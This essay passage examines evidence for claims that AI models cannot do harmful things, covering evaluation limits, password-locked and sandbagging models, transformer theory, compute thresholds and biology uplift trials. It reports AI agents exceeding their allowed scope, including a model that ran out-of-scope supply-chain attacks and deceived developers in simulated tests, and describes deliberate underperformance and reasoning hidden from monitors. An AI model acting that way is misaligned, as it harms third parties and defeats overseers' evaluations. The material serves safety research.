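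In their most interesting objection, the reviewers question whether severe harm requires stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and caused estimated losses of $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In 2012 a faulty software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million. Nobody was hiding anything in either case. The CrowdStrike losses were well above the $1 billion the reviewers use to define severe harm, though Knight Capital's were below it.

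Both events were accidents, and a model that meant to cause such damage would still have to get its change past human reviewers. But it would need to hide only one bad change among many ordinary ones, which takes much less stealth than the best humans are capable of. If so, a model could fail DeepMind's stealth tests and still be able to cause the damage. The second premise of Clymer and colleagues is supposed to rule out this kind of gap.

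The reviewers also objected that DeepMind did not say what would make the argument invalid. Situational awareness makes a model more useful, so a developer will be working to add one of the abilities that the safety argument needs the model to lack. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* reworks the safety case to rely mainly on control measures, and says there are strong reasons to remove the inability branch altogether. But AISI expects even arguments based on safeguards to include some inability claims, such as that the system isn't capable enough to deliberately get around the safeguards.

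### When a developer cannot rule out a capability

In August 2026 OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that its then unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had reached the "critical" level of cyber capability, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*. The statement is about OpenAI's evidence and leaves open whether the model has the capability. But the developer has the burden of proof, so a developer that can't rule out a dangerous capability can no longer make an inability argument and needs another kind of argument.

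A developer can be in this position when a model gets the maximum score on a test. OpenAI reports in *Path to Astra* that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether it can turn known vulnerabilities into working attacks. A perfect score doesn't show how much more the model can do. It can also mean that the model saw the answers during training, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. During that test, the model found and used two vulnerabilities that nobody had reported.

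Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved none of the challenges in the most difficult category of a benchmark based on real software and hardware, and left most of the medium and hard ones unsolved. But the model also found and exploited several previously unknown vulnerabilities, some in widely used software. The failures therefore support only a narrow claim about the hardest targets, not a general claim that the model can't find dangerous flaws.

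### How testing a model differs from attacking a cipher

A failed attempt to get a model to do something is evidence that it can't, much as a failed attack on a cipher is evidence that the cipher is secure. The same rule applies to how much each failure proves, but most of the differences between the two kinds of attempt make the evidence about models weaker.

Cryptographers have attacked AES in public for more than 25 years, and anyone who breaks it would become famous. A developer's own tests of an AI model have to fit between training and release. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues spent three months on a single round of review and noted that developers are under intense commercial pressure to release products. Outsiders can't test a model before release unless the developer gives them access, and they may not learn what the internal tests found.

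Most of the searching for methods happens after release. If 20 testers work full time for six weeks, they put in 4,800 hours. A million users who each spend one hour with the model put in about 200 times as much. Nearly all of them have harmless aims, but they still discover better prompts and tools, which others can then use to cause harm. A malicious user who finds a method also has good reason to keep it secret, so a year without reported methods after release is weaker evidence than a year without reported attacks in cryptanalysis.

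The model can also change, whereas the AES specification stays the same and only the attackers improve. Users add tools and memory to a model, and anyone who has the weights can train it further. Lee and colleagues point out that companies often build products on another company's model, which may change without notice. After such a change, an earlier test result describes a system that is no longer in use.

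A model may also fail a test because it doesn't try. Claude Mythos Preview's early failures on AES happened this way, and they can be explained without assuming that the model was hiding anything. Deliberate underperformance, known as sandbagging, would be harder to detect because a model, unlike a cipher, could recognise a test and fail it in a believable way.

Testers have some advantages over cryptanalysts. They can look at partial successes, remove a model's safety training and fine-tune it for the task, which ordinary users of a hosted model may be unable to do. This is why Barnett and Thiergart accept that testing could work against human misuse. But a developer who relies on this advantage loses it if someone steals the weights.

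### "Cannot" and "rarely does"

A model that can do something harmful may still do it only occasionally. Clymer and colleagues use the term "trustworthiness argument" for the claim that a system capable of causing harm won't do so. This kind of argument needs different evidence from an inability argument.

AISI's tests of GPT-6 Astra before its release in September 2026 show the difference. The model worked on a security exercise in a simulated environment, with the classifiers that normally block such activity switched off. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that in 29.2% of runs the model completed a supply-chain attack on targets outside the scope of the exercise, planting malicious code in software that other people use. It invented identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate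 security reviews. The older GPT-5.6 Sol completed one in 6.3% of runs, and GPT-5.5 in none.

A single completed attack refutes the claim that a model can't carry out such an attack in the simulation. The percentage measures how often it does so under particular conditions. GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission first and received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes took as approval. A plain refusal might have lowered the rate. When AISI rewrote the instructions to state that only the listed local systems were in scope, complete attacks still occurred occasionally. The model may also have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation, which AISI considers the main limitation of the result.

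GPT-5.5 carried out no attacks, but that doesn't establish inability either. Suppose each model had 48 runs, which would fit the newer models' percentages if one attacked 14 times and the other 3. By the rule of three, no attacks in 48 runs is compatible with a true rate of about 6%, roughly the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's. To test whether GPT-5.5 can carry out the attack, testers would have to tell it to attempt the attack and give it as much help as they could.

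Frequencies also vary with the setting. OpenAI's safety overview describes GPT-6 Astra as "significantly less likely" than GPT-5.6 Sol to take misaligned and potentially destructive actions in realistic browsing and office work. AISI found the opposite in its security exercise. Both results can be correct, and a user who knew only one would be misled about how the newer model behaves.

Such behaviour has also occurred outside simulations. AISI reports in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that it ran one security challenge 122 times with several models in July 2026, and that in 10 runs (about 8%) an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the live internet. If each run of a similar task carried the same independent risk, a company that ran the task ten times would have a better than even chance of at least one incident.

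A low success rate offers even less protection against deliberate misuse, because the user can keep trying. Suppose a model completes a harmful task once in 100 attempts and each attempt costs $10. A user who can recognise a success would spend about $1,000 on average to get one. "It rarely works" is then a claim about cost, and that cost falls whenever the model becomes cheaper or more reliable.

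## AI limits argued from mathematics and computing cost

None of the six premises in the standard inability argument rests on a proof. But mathematicians have proved that some kinds of neural network can't compute certain things. The best-known proof is more than fifty years old, and many people applied it to networks it didn't cover.

### What a single-layer perceptron cannot compute

A perceptron, a simple neural network that Frank Rosenblatt developed in the late 1950s, multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. It outputs 1 if the total is above a threshold t and 0 otherwise. Suppose it has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should output 1 only when exactly one of them is 1. When both inputs are 0, the total is 0 and the output should be 0, so t can't be negative. Either input alone must take the total over the threshold, so w₁ > t and w₂ > t. But then w₁ + w₂ > 2t ≥ t, and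 the perceptron wrongly outputs 1 when both inputs are 1. No choice of weights avoids this, so training can't fix it.

In *Perceptrons* (1969), Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved much more general results of this kind. Their perceptron first computes features of an image, each from a limited number of points, and then weighs the features. It can determine whether the number of black points is odd only if at least one feature depends on every point. To determine whether a figure is in one piece, it needs features that depend on more and more points as the image grows.

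A second layer solves the two-input problem. One unit detects that at least one input is 1, another detects that both are, and the output unit subtracts the second signal from the first. Minsky and Papert knew that their theorems didn't extend to deeper networks. Their "intuitive judgment" was that adding layers would be unproductive, and they invited others to test it. Many readers nevertheless took the book as a judgment against neural networks in general, and it helped discourage American funding agencies from supporting them. In the 1980s researchers showed that backpropagation could train networks with several layers. The theorems about one layer are still correct, but the claim about deeper networks, which had rested on nobody knowing how to train them, was wrong.

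### One pass through a transformer

Today's language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or parts of words) and process them in a fixed number of layers. Each layer works on all the tokens at once, using the results of the layer below. A transformer with 100 layers therefore does 100 rounds of computation to produce its next token, whether the input is a short question or a whole book. A longer input only adds work to each round.

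In *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) survey the theorems that make this limit precise. They compare a transformer with a circuit made of simple gates, whose depth is the longest chain of gates from input to output. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that constant-depth circuits of "and", "or", "not" and majority gates can solve, if the number of gates grows no faster than a power of the input length. Mathematicians prove that a one-pass transformer can solve only problems in TC⁰ by replacing each part of a layer with a small circuit and stacking the results. The circuit's depth is fixed because the number of layers is fixed.

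Some simple problems probably fall outside TC⁰. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) lists three: simulating machines with a fixed number of internal states, deciding whether a route connects two points in a network of one-way links, and solving linear equations. Tracking five cups through a long series of shuffles is an example of the first. Each shuffle starts from the result of the previous one, and a one-pass transformer eventually runs out of layers.

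"Probably" is necessary because nobody has proved that these problems are outside TC⁰. Most experts believe that TC⁰ is much smaller than the class P, which contains every problem an ordinary computer can solve in time that grows as a power of the input length. But Kolaitis and Sengupta note that the two classes could still be equal. The claim that a one-pass transformer can't follow the cups therefore combines a theorem with a no-known-method claim, much as the claim that Kyber is secure does.

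One limit can be proved without such an assumption. If a transformer stores each number with a fixed precision, as real models do, the computations it can do in one pass belong to a smaller class of circuits, which have no majority gates. Mathematicians have proved that circuits in this class can't compute a majority, so such a transformer can't tell in one pass, for strings of every length, whether a string contains more ones than zeros. This is a genuine impossibility claim about AI models, but it concerns a simple counting task.

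### Writing out the intermediate steps

A model can get around the limit on depth by writing down its intermediate results, a technique called chain of thought. Each token it writes becomes part of its input for the next pass. To follow the cups, it writes their order after every shuffle, so no pass has to handle more than one shuffle.

How much this helps depends on the number of steps. Merrill and Sabharwal found no concrete problem that a logarithmic number of steps, about 20 for an input of a million tokens, would help solve. If the number of steps is proportional to the input length, a transformer can simulate any machine with a fixed number of states. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) points out that this is a real gain only if TC⁰ is smaller than the class NC¹, as most experts believe it is. If the number of steps can grow as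 the square of the input length, a transformer can also solve the route problem. If it can grow as any fixed power of the input length, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P.

In the proof of that last result, the transformer imitates a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. The transformer has no tape, so it writes down every move. It identifies the symbol being read by adding up the past movements to get the machine's position, then looking up what the machine last wrote there. Merrill and Sabharwal used an idealised form of attention, the mechanism that lets a transformer look back at earlier tokens. Kolaitis and Sengupta cite a 2026 proof that transformers with the usual form of attention can imitate any Turing machine if the number of steps is unlimited.

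*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) reports experiments in which transformers learned four arithmetic tasks. On the three tasks that must be solved step by step, the transformers had to write out steps to represent the correct answer.

The steps don't have to be in words. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) discusses transformers that send their internal state through the same layers repeatedly. These can do any deterministic computation that written steps allow, in the same number of rounds. A developer who monitors a model by reading its written reasoning therefore can't assume that all long reasoning will appear there.

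### What the theorems leave open

These theorems concern inputs of every length, but a real model accepts inputs only up to a maximum length. Within that limit, a model with enough layers might follow every shuffle in one pass. In the theorems, solving the problem also means answering every input correctly, so a model that is right 99% of the time doesn't contradict them.

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. The same reasoning rules out a program that finds every flaw in all software. People and AI models still find flaws regularly, because finding one flaw in one program is much easier, and one flaw can be enough for an attacker.

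Once a model can write out its steps, the theorems rule out almost nothing that an ordinary computer can do. They also don't show what training will produce. A network may be able to represent a solution that training never finds, and developers can discover this only by testing. Kolaitis and Sengupta call relating the theory to real trained models a central challenge. In practice, each step also costs money, and Merrill and Sabharwal expect that running a large transformer for a polynomial number of steps would usually be intractable.

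### The cost of training a capable model

Suppose that training a certain model costs $100 million and that a criminal group has $1 million. Its budget is too small by a factor of 100. If better methods reduce the computation needed by a factor r every year, the formula for when a cost claim lapses gives

T = ln 100 / ln r.

The group could afford the model after about 4.2 years if r is 3, and after about 2.6 years if r is 6.

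The figure of 3 comes from a 2024 study of models released between 2012 and 2023. The figure of 6 comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Google DeepMind and Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks progress in AI. They combined the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale of capability. To separate the effect of better methods from that of more computation, they used three generations of Meta's Llama models. The models in each generation differ in size but share a training method, so comparing them shows how much capability extra computation adds. The researchers attributed the rest of the industry's progress to better methods.

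Their estimate is very uncertain. The first two generations of Llama gave factors of 5 and 4, the third gave 20, and the full range ran from 1 to 50. In February 2026, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gave a best guess of 10, with an 80% chance that the true value lay between 2 and 50. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, a research institute that warns about the dangers of advanced AI, estimated a factor of 16 to 60 per year for developers catching up with capabilities that others had already reached.

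| Estimate | Yearly reduction in computation | Years until $1 million is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 study | 3 times | 4.2 |
| Ho and colleagues, central estimate | 6 times | 2.6 |
| Ho and colleagues, full range | 1 to 50 times | never to 1.2 |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10 times | 2.0 |
| MIRI, catching up | 16 to 60 times | 1.7 to 1.1 |

The calculation leaves out falling hardware prices. If the price of computing also halved every two years, the 4.2 years would fall to 3.2 and the 2.6 years to 2.2.

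New methods may help a small group less than the averages suggest. Epoch AI describes an experiment in which a transformer needed 6.3 times less computation than an older design in a small training run, and 26 times less in a run 30 times larger. If many improvements help most at large scale, a group with $1 million would gain less from them than a big company would.

The group can instead train its model on the outputs of a stronger one, a technique called distillation. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capabilities of an earlier language model and took 3% of the computation used to train that model. An estimate of the cost of training from scratch doesn't apply to this method.

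### Legal thresholds set in training compute

Some laws use the computation spent on training to decide which models need special attention. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. California's 2025 law on frontier models applies above 10²⁶. Such a threshold depends on the cost claim that developers can't produce a sufficiently dangerous model with less computation.

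That claim weakens as methods improve. If a capability took 10²⁵ operations to train in 2023 and the requirement falls sixfold each year, it takes about 5 × 10²² in 2026. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, released in March 2023, took 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations, and scores the model 126 on its index of general capability. DeepSeek-V3.2, released in December 2025, took about a fifth as much computation and scores 146. DeepSeek-V3.2 would fall below the European threshold, which the much weaker GPT-4 would exceed. Grok 4, from xAI, scores only 147, although Epoch AI's speculative estimate of its training computation is more than 100 times that of DeepSeek-V3.2.

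The thresholds are still useful because a developer can estimate the computation before training begins, when there is no model to test, and a regulator can then concentrate on a small number of companies. The European Commission can also designate models below the threshold. But staying below the threshold is weak evidence that a model lacks dangerous capabilities, and that evidence gets weaker every year the threshold stays the same.

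### What happens when a developer releases the weights

A group that can't afford to train a model can download one with the same capability if another developer publishes its weights. That developer has already spent the $100 million on training, and copying the file costs almost nothing. A claim that the group cannot get the capability because training costs too much therefore stops being true on the day of release, however slowly methods are improving.

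Open-weight models have recently followed closed ones quite quickly. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months on its general index from January 2026, compared with three months in its October 2025 analysis. AISI's July 2026 study of computer attacks, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, found that the open model GLM-5.2 performed about as well on 70 short tasks as closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network, it got as far as a model almost seven months older. The corresponding lag in 2025 was six to ten months. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag on cyber tasks at six to seven months for a newer model, GLM-5.3.

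The true lag may be longer. *How far behind are open models?* compared public benchmarks with private ones, which are harder for developers to prepare for, and found that public benchmarks underestimated the gap by almost a factor of two. AISI also warned that its result didn't predict whether open models would match the large jumps that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. British and American government testers later found that a stronger open model, Kimi K3, was still far behind the leading American models at exploiting software flaws, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

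Even if the lag is a year, it is shorter than most of the waiting times in the table. It also depends on what a few companies, mainly Chinese ones, decide to publish, which nobody can calculate from the price of computing. A company that stopped releasing its best models would lengthen the lag, but those already released would remain available. AISI points out that users can remove the safeguards from downloaded weights and run copies where no developer can monitor or withdraw them.

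The remaining obstacle is the cost of running the model, which is much smaller. AISI estimated that one long attempt at its simulated network attack cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a weaker model that made less progress, compared with about $85 for two closed models. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes, at roughly $1,000 each. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. At that rate, a task that costs 100 times too much becomes affordable in two to three years. Running costs can still limit an attacker who needs thousands of copies working for months.

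### Barriers that would stop any system

An inability argument gets weaker as models become more capable and cheaper. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, instead propose building barriers that would hold against any AI system. They argue that however intelligent a system is, "it can't do what's provably impossible".

Tegmark and Omohundro propose that each program carry a mathematical proof that it meets a formal safety specification, and that hardware be built to run only programs with valid proofs. A DNA synthesis machine, for example, would not operate without a proof that the order was safe. Finding such proofs might take a very capable AI system, but checking them takes little computation and doesn't require trusting the system that found them. Developers would no longer have to ask whether their tests had revealed everything a model could do. Tegmark and Omohundro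 compare the hardware restriction to a law of physics, since running a forbidden program on such a chip would be as impossible as building a perpetual motion machine.

Engineers have proved properties of software on a small scale. Tegmark and Omohundro cite seL4, the core of an operating system, which they say took "gargantuan effort" to verify. They expect AI to make such work fast enough for much larger systems, but they doubt that the resulting programs will be neural networks, which are too messy to verify easily.

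The comparison with physics is too strong. Conservation of energy holds for every machine, whereas a chip blocks a program only if the manufacturer built the chip correctly and nobody has tampered with it. As with the reused one-time pads, a valid proof offers no protection when one of its premises is false. In 2014 researchers showed that a program could change data in some memory chips just by repeatedly reading neighbouring cells. A proof about software doesn't cover that attack if the proof assumes that memory keeps its contents.

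The AI researcher Ben Goertzel had raised more general doubts about provably safe AI before this proposal appeared. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes him as saying that a proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physicists next revise their theories. He also suspected that any design simple enough to prove safe would need an infeasible amount of computation. The first objection matters less for a lock or a chip than for a superintelligent system, since engineers understand the physics of chips well. The second doesn't clearly apply to checking individual programs, which is much easier than predicting everything an advanced AI will do.

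Writing the specification is a harder problem. Tegmark and Omohundro sensibly put off goals such as "don't drive humanity extinct" and start with simpler ones, such as making it impossible to enter a computer without valid credentials. But that specification would still admit an attacker who tricked an employee into revealing a password. A specification for the DNA machine would have to define formally which sequences are harmful, and biologists can't yet predict that reliably from a sequence alone.

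The barriers would also have to cover every machine capable of the harm. Tegmark and Omohundro call for global standards that all makers of powerful hardware would have to follow. The processors already in data centres don't check for proofs, and people who have downloaded a model's weights can run the model on those processors.

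## What AI tests have missed and how long their negative results lasted

Until such barriers exist, a developer who claims that a model can't do something has to rely on tests. When a model fails a test, the testers usually can't tell whether a better method would have worked. Several research groups have avoided this problem by hiding an ability in a model and then trying to recover it. They know what the model can do, so they can measure how much a test missed.

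### Abilities hidden behind a password

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, distinguish between possessing an ability and exhibiting it. A model possesses an ability if some reasonable prompt would bring it out, even if nobody has found that prompt. (A request to translate French words that comes with a French-English dictionary isn't reasonable in this sense, because it supplies the ability.)

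Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to perform well when the prompt contained a password and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model, so in ordinary tests the models scored only as well as the weaker one. They did this for writing code, solving mathematics problems, explaining mistakes in code and answering multiple-choice questions, then tried to recover the hidden performance without the password.

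On tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single good worked example often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer gives the model little to learn from. Examples from one subject usually unlocked other subjects too, even when the researchers had locked each with a different password. Fine-tuning fell short only on explaining mistakes in code, where training on the reference answers never brought the model up to its performance with the password.

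When the examples came from a weaker model, the fine-tuned model did better than the weaker one but often stayed far below its real ability, however many examples it saw. Testers face the same problem whenever a model may be better at a dangerous task than anyone who could demonstrate it. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that Anthropic had tested Claude 3 for dangerous abilities by fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude, which weakens the conclusion that Claude 3 lacked those abilities.

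If testers have no good examples but can recognise a correct answer, they can let the model try repeatedly and train it on its best attempts. This recovered most of the hidden ability in coding. It did much worse in mathematics, where the locked model imitated a very weak one and so produced few correct solutions to learn from. In one version of the method, the model made 640 attempts in each of 50 rounds. If a model is right once in 100,000 attempts, there is a 73% chance that all 32,000 attempts are wrong, so training has nothing to reinforce.

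A password is a simple switch, and an ability that a model fails to show for some other reason may be harder to bring out. In a small experiment, models trained with the lock in place from the start needed two to four times as many examples to unlock as models that had it added later. The experiments also cover only abilities that a prompt could have brought out, not any that a model might gain from new tools.

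### Testers who did not know which models were hiding something

In those experiments the researchers knew that every model was locked. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a study led by AISI in which the testers did not know which models were deliberately underperforming. One team prepared five models, and a second team of three or four people had to identify any that were underperforming on purpose. Two of the models did so on some tests. The other three were harmless, though two of those showed odd behaviour that might look suspicious.

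In the first phase, the testers had 160 person-hours. They could read the models' answers, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity, but they could not train the models. They classified one of the five models correctly. They gave each of the harmless models a more than 90% chance of hiding something, and wrote that Cedar, one of the two models that were hiding something, was "the only model that should be deployed".

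Prompting badly misled the testers, who expected a good prompt to improve a model with a hidden ability more than other models. Apparently unrelated prompts also raised the scores of harmless models, and Cedar typically gained less from prompting than some harmless models did. The testers also misjudged a harmless model that was a copy of a small, well-known model, which the first team had padded to look larger. They found its ordinary mistakes suspicious because they expected more from a model of its apparent size.

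In the second phase, the testers had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. Fine-tuning Cedar on one correct demonstration revealed that it had been underperforming, and the testers raised their estimate of the probability that it was hiding something from 25% to 96%. They still classified only two of the five models correctly. They ran out of time before trying the method on the security challenges, the only test on which the other underperforming model held back. When the researchers later tried it there, that model's score rose by 35 percentage points.

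The password had raised scores by only 13 points on those challenges, so training did more than undo the hiding. It also raised some scores of the harmless models, by about 10 points for one of them on a difficult science test, so a rise after training is poor evidence that a model was hiding something. This matters less for an inability argument, because the developer needs to know how well the model can perform after training, whatever the reason for the improvement. Taylor and colleagues recommend training models on the test tasks themselves for this purpose. Training on other tasks did not reliably work when a model underperformed on only one kind of test, so testers need at least one good demonstration of the task they are worried about.

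The study is too small to give a failure rate. Training recovered the full performance of both underperforming models in the main game, but with only two cases, the method's failure rate could be as high as 78% at the 95% confidence level. Both models also came from the same original model. The researchers warn that a model that hid an ability for reasons of its own might resist training, unlike these two.

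### A recovery method that was supposed to fail

*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways to recover hidden abilities. It found that prompting and fine-tuning could work but activation steering, which changes a model's internal activity while it runs, could not. On coding tasks, only fine-tuning worked. About eighteen months later, *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026) reported that a different kind of steering did work on multiple-choice questions.

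They measured the gap between a model's score when it underperforms and its score when it answers honestly. Across eleven password-locked models, the new method recovered between 94% and 101% of that gap, about as much as fine-tuning. On three of the models from *The Elicitation Game*, it recovered 99%, 94% and 44%. The earlier conclusion about steering was accurate for the version tested, but applied to steering in general it was only a no-known-method claim, and it lasted about a year and a half.

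The method has an important limitation outside the laboratory because it compares the model's internal activity when it answers honestly with its activity when it underperforms, and the tester needs a few examples of each. A tester who doesn't know whether a model is hiding anything may have no honest examples to use. The method also gave mixed results on coding and recovered nothing from a model that Le and colleagues had altered in another way. Fine-tuning is still the most widely adopted approach, and a strong one, according to *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (November 2026).

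### Cheap improvements after training

Fine-tuning can recover an ability that a model already has, but users may also add abilities that it lacked when the developer tested it. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, collected published results on such improvements and converted them to a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. If a model trained with computation C scores as well after an improvement as an unimproved model trained with computation C′ would, the gain is C′/C.

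Toolformer was a fairly small model that researchers had fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat GPT-3, which had taken about 20 times as much computation to train, on tests of factual knowledge and mathematics. The fine-tuning therefore improved its results on these tests as much as a more than 20-fold increase in training computation would have, and it took about 0.1% as much computation as the original training.

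| Improvement | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning to use tools (Toolformer) | over 20 on several tests | about 0.1% | unchanged |
| Solved examples in the prompt | over 26 on one set of tests, lower on others | none | 5 to 50 times higher |
| Reasoning step by step | over 9 on many tests | none | 10 times higher |
| Agent software that plans and retries | over 10 on a coding test | none | about 80 times higher |
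| Choosing the best of 100 answers | over 26 on a mathematics test | about 0.05% | 200 times higher |

Most of the improvements in the survey had gains above 5, and fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation for GPT-4 cost about $50 million. Fine-tuning at 1% of that would cost $500,000, and the cheapest fine-tuning they found, at under 0.01%, would cost less than $5,000. Improving such a model is therefore affordable for many groups that could never train one.

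These figures are rough. The researchers ran no experiments of their own and had little confidence in any single estimate. The gains were also often narrow. Training a model to follow instructions produced a more than 3,900-fold gain on tests of following instructions but no gain on many other tests. Nobody knew how large the total gain from combining several improvements would be.

Davidson and colleagues suggested that developers leave a "safety buffer" by introducing safeguards before a model reaches the level they consider dangerous. If later improvements might help as much as a 20-fold increase in training computation, the buffer has to cover whatever a model trained with that much computation could do. Barnett and Thiergart doubt that developers can rely on such buffers when forecasting what future models will do. Developers usually plan to watch for weaker abilities that should appear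 before the dangerous one, but they may appear at the same time, for instance because one advance produces both.

The survey is three years old, and developers have since built tool use and step-by-step reasoning into their models. Testers are now less likely to miss those gains, but the software around a model still makes a large difference to its results. *ClawsBench* (2026) measured how well AI agents did office tasks in simulated workspaces. When agents received no guidance about the workspace, 39% to 65% of runs ended within three steps. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 17% of tasks with only the tool definitions built into Claude Code, Anthropic's own agent software, and 63% with full guidance in a program called OpenClaw. GPT-5.4 completed 30% with OpenAI's Codex and 53% with full guidance in OpenClaw.

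The change of program explains little of this, because the programs differed by at most six percentage points once every agent had full guidance. The choice of model also mattered less than the guidance, since the best five models scored within ten points of one another. *ClawsBench* calls the low scores an "information floor" rather than a capability floor. A tester who reported 17% would mainly have measured the agent's lack of information about its surroundings.

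### A laboratory trial with no significant effect

Some tests measure whether people can do more with a model's help than without it. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, for 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 had only the internet.

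Participants worked alone on tasks that together resemble the procedure for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was how many completed all three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus of a type used in gene therapy. Four of the 77 participants with AI models completed them (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The difference was far from statistically significant.

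The trial doesn't support the claim that AI cannot help novices make viruses. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without the models and 40.4% with them. But so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, by the researchers' own later calculation.

The rule used earlier for failed searches shows how little such a result proves. Suppose someone thinks beforehand that the models are as likely to double the odds as to make no difference. The trial would fail to find a significant effect about 95% of the time if the models made no difference, and 64% of the time if they doubled the odds. Learning only that it found none should raise the probability of "no difference" from 50% to

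0.95 / (0.95 + 0.64) = 60%.

Other measurements from the trial suggest a modest benefit. In the group with AI models, 68.8% of participants grew the cells, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. Among participants who attended nearly all the sessions, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5%, and that difference was significant. The group with AI models also had the higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers monitored.

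Hong and colleagues then combined the results from all the tasks and estimated that the models made a person about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. The 95% interval was 0.74 to 2.62, a range from reducing the chance of success by a quarter to more than doubling it. They ran this analysis only after seeing how few people finished, so it deserves less weight than the comparison they had planned. But it does make a very large effect unlikely, such as novices becoming ten times as likely to succeed.

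Nine novices in the trial did this kind of work, five of them without an AI model, so it is false that novices can't do it at all. But they had a fully equipped laboratory, and the researchers had split the work into separate tasks and simplified some of them, so the trial doesn't show that a novice could manage the whole procedure alone.

The participants may also have got less from the models than a determined user would. They received only four hours of training, and 40% of those with AI access never uploaded a photograph for a model to examine. However, participants who used the models more did no better at growing cells, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Hong and colleagues say their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case, partly because models and the tools around them have since improved.

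### Larger effects on computer-based tasks

Novices gained much more when they didn't have to handle equipment. Zhang (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as novices with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The novices with models also beat experts on three of the four sets of tasks that had an expert comparison. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, so a test that measures only what novices achieve with a model can miss part of what the model can do.

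*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of this research, concludes that AI may help considerably more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work. It adds that people with basic university training in biology may benefit more than novices, because they ask better questions and can judge the answers. If so, even a large trial with novices would underestimate how much AI could help some users. The review also cites evidence that current models can accurately guide a user through recovering a live virus from synthetic DNA.

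Developers still sometimes treat a weak result as proof that a model can't help. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a small trial in which novices had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus. Some relied entirely on Beam, the company's new model, and the others on Kimi K3. No laboratory tested the plans, the results were not statistically significant, and one participant's result was an outlier. The company nevertheless wrote that "we can only conclude that neither model offers material bio uplift" to novices.

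That conclusion doesn't follow, because the trial compared the two models only with each other and could not show how much either helped compared with no model. It also had so few participants that it could easily have missed a difference between the models. A more accurate conclusion would have been that the trial found no clear evidence either way.

### How long low scores lasted

People also rely on negative results about AI in general, such as a finding that no model can solve a particular benchmark. Several of these results lasted only months.

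FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems from Epoch AI. The best model scored about 5% when the set appeared in July 2025. In September 2026, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%. The two scores come from different versions of the test, because Epoch AI replaced the original 50 problems with a corrected set of 43 in June 2026. It had found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, so the test may have marked some correct early answers wrong. Even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had errors and the best 2025 model had answered all of those correctly, this would explain less than half of the rise.

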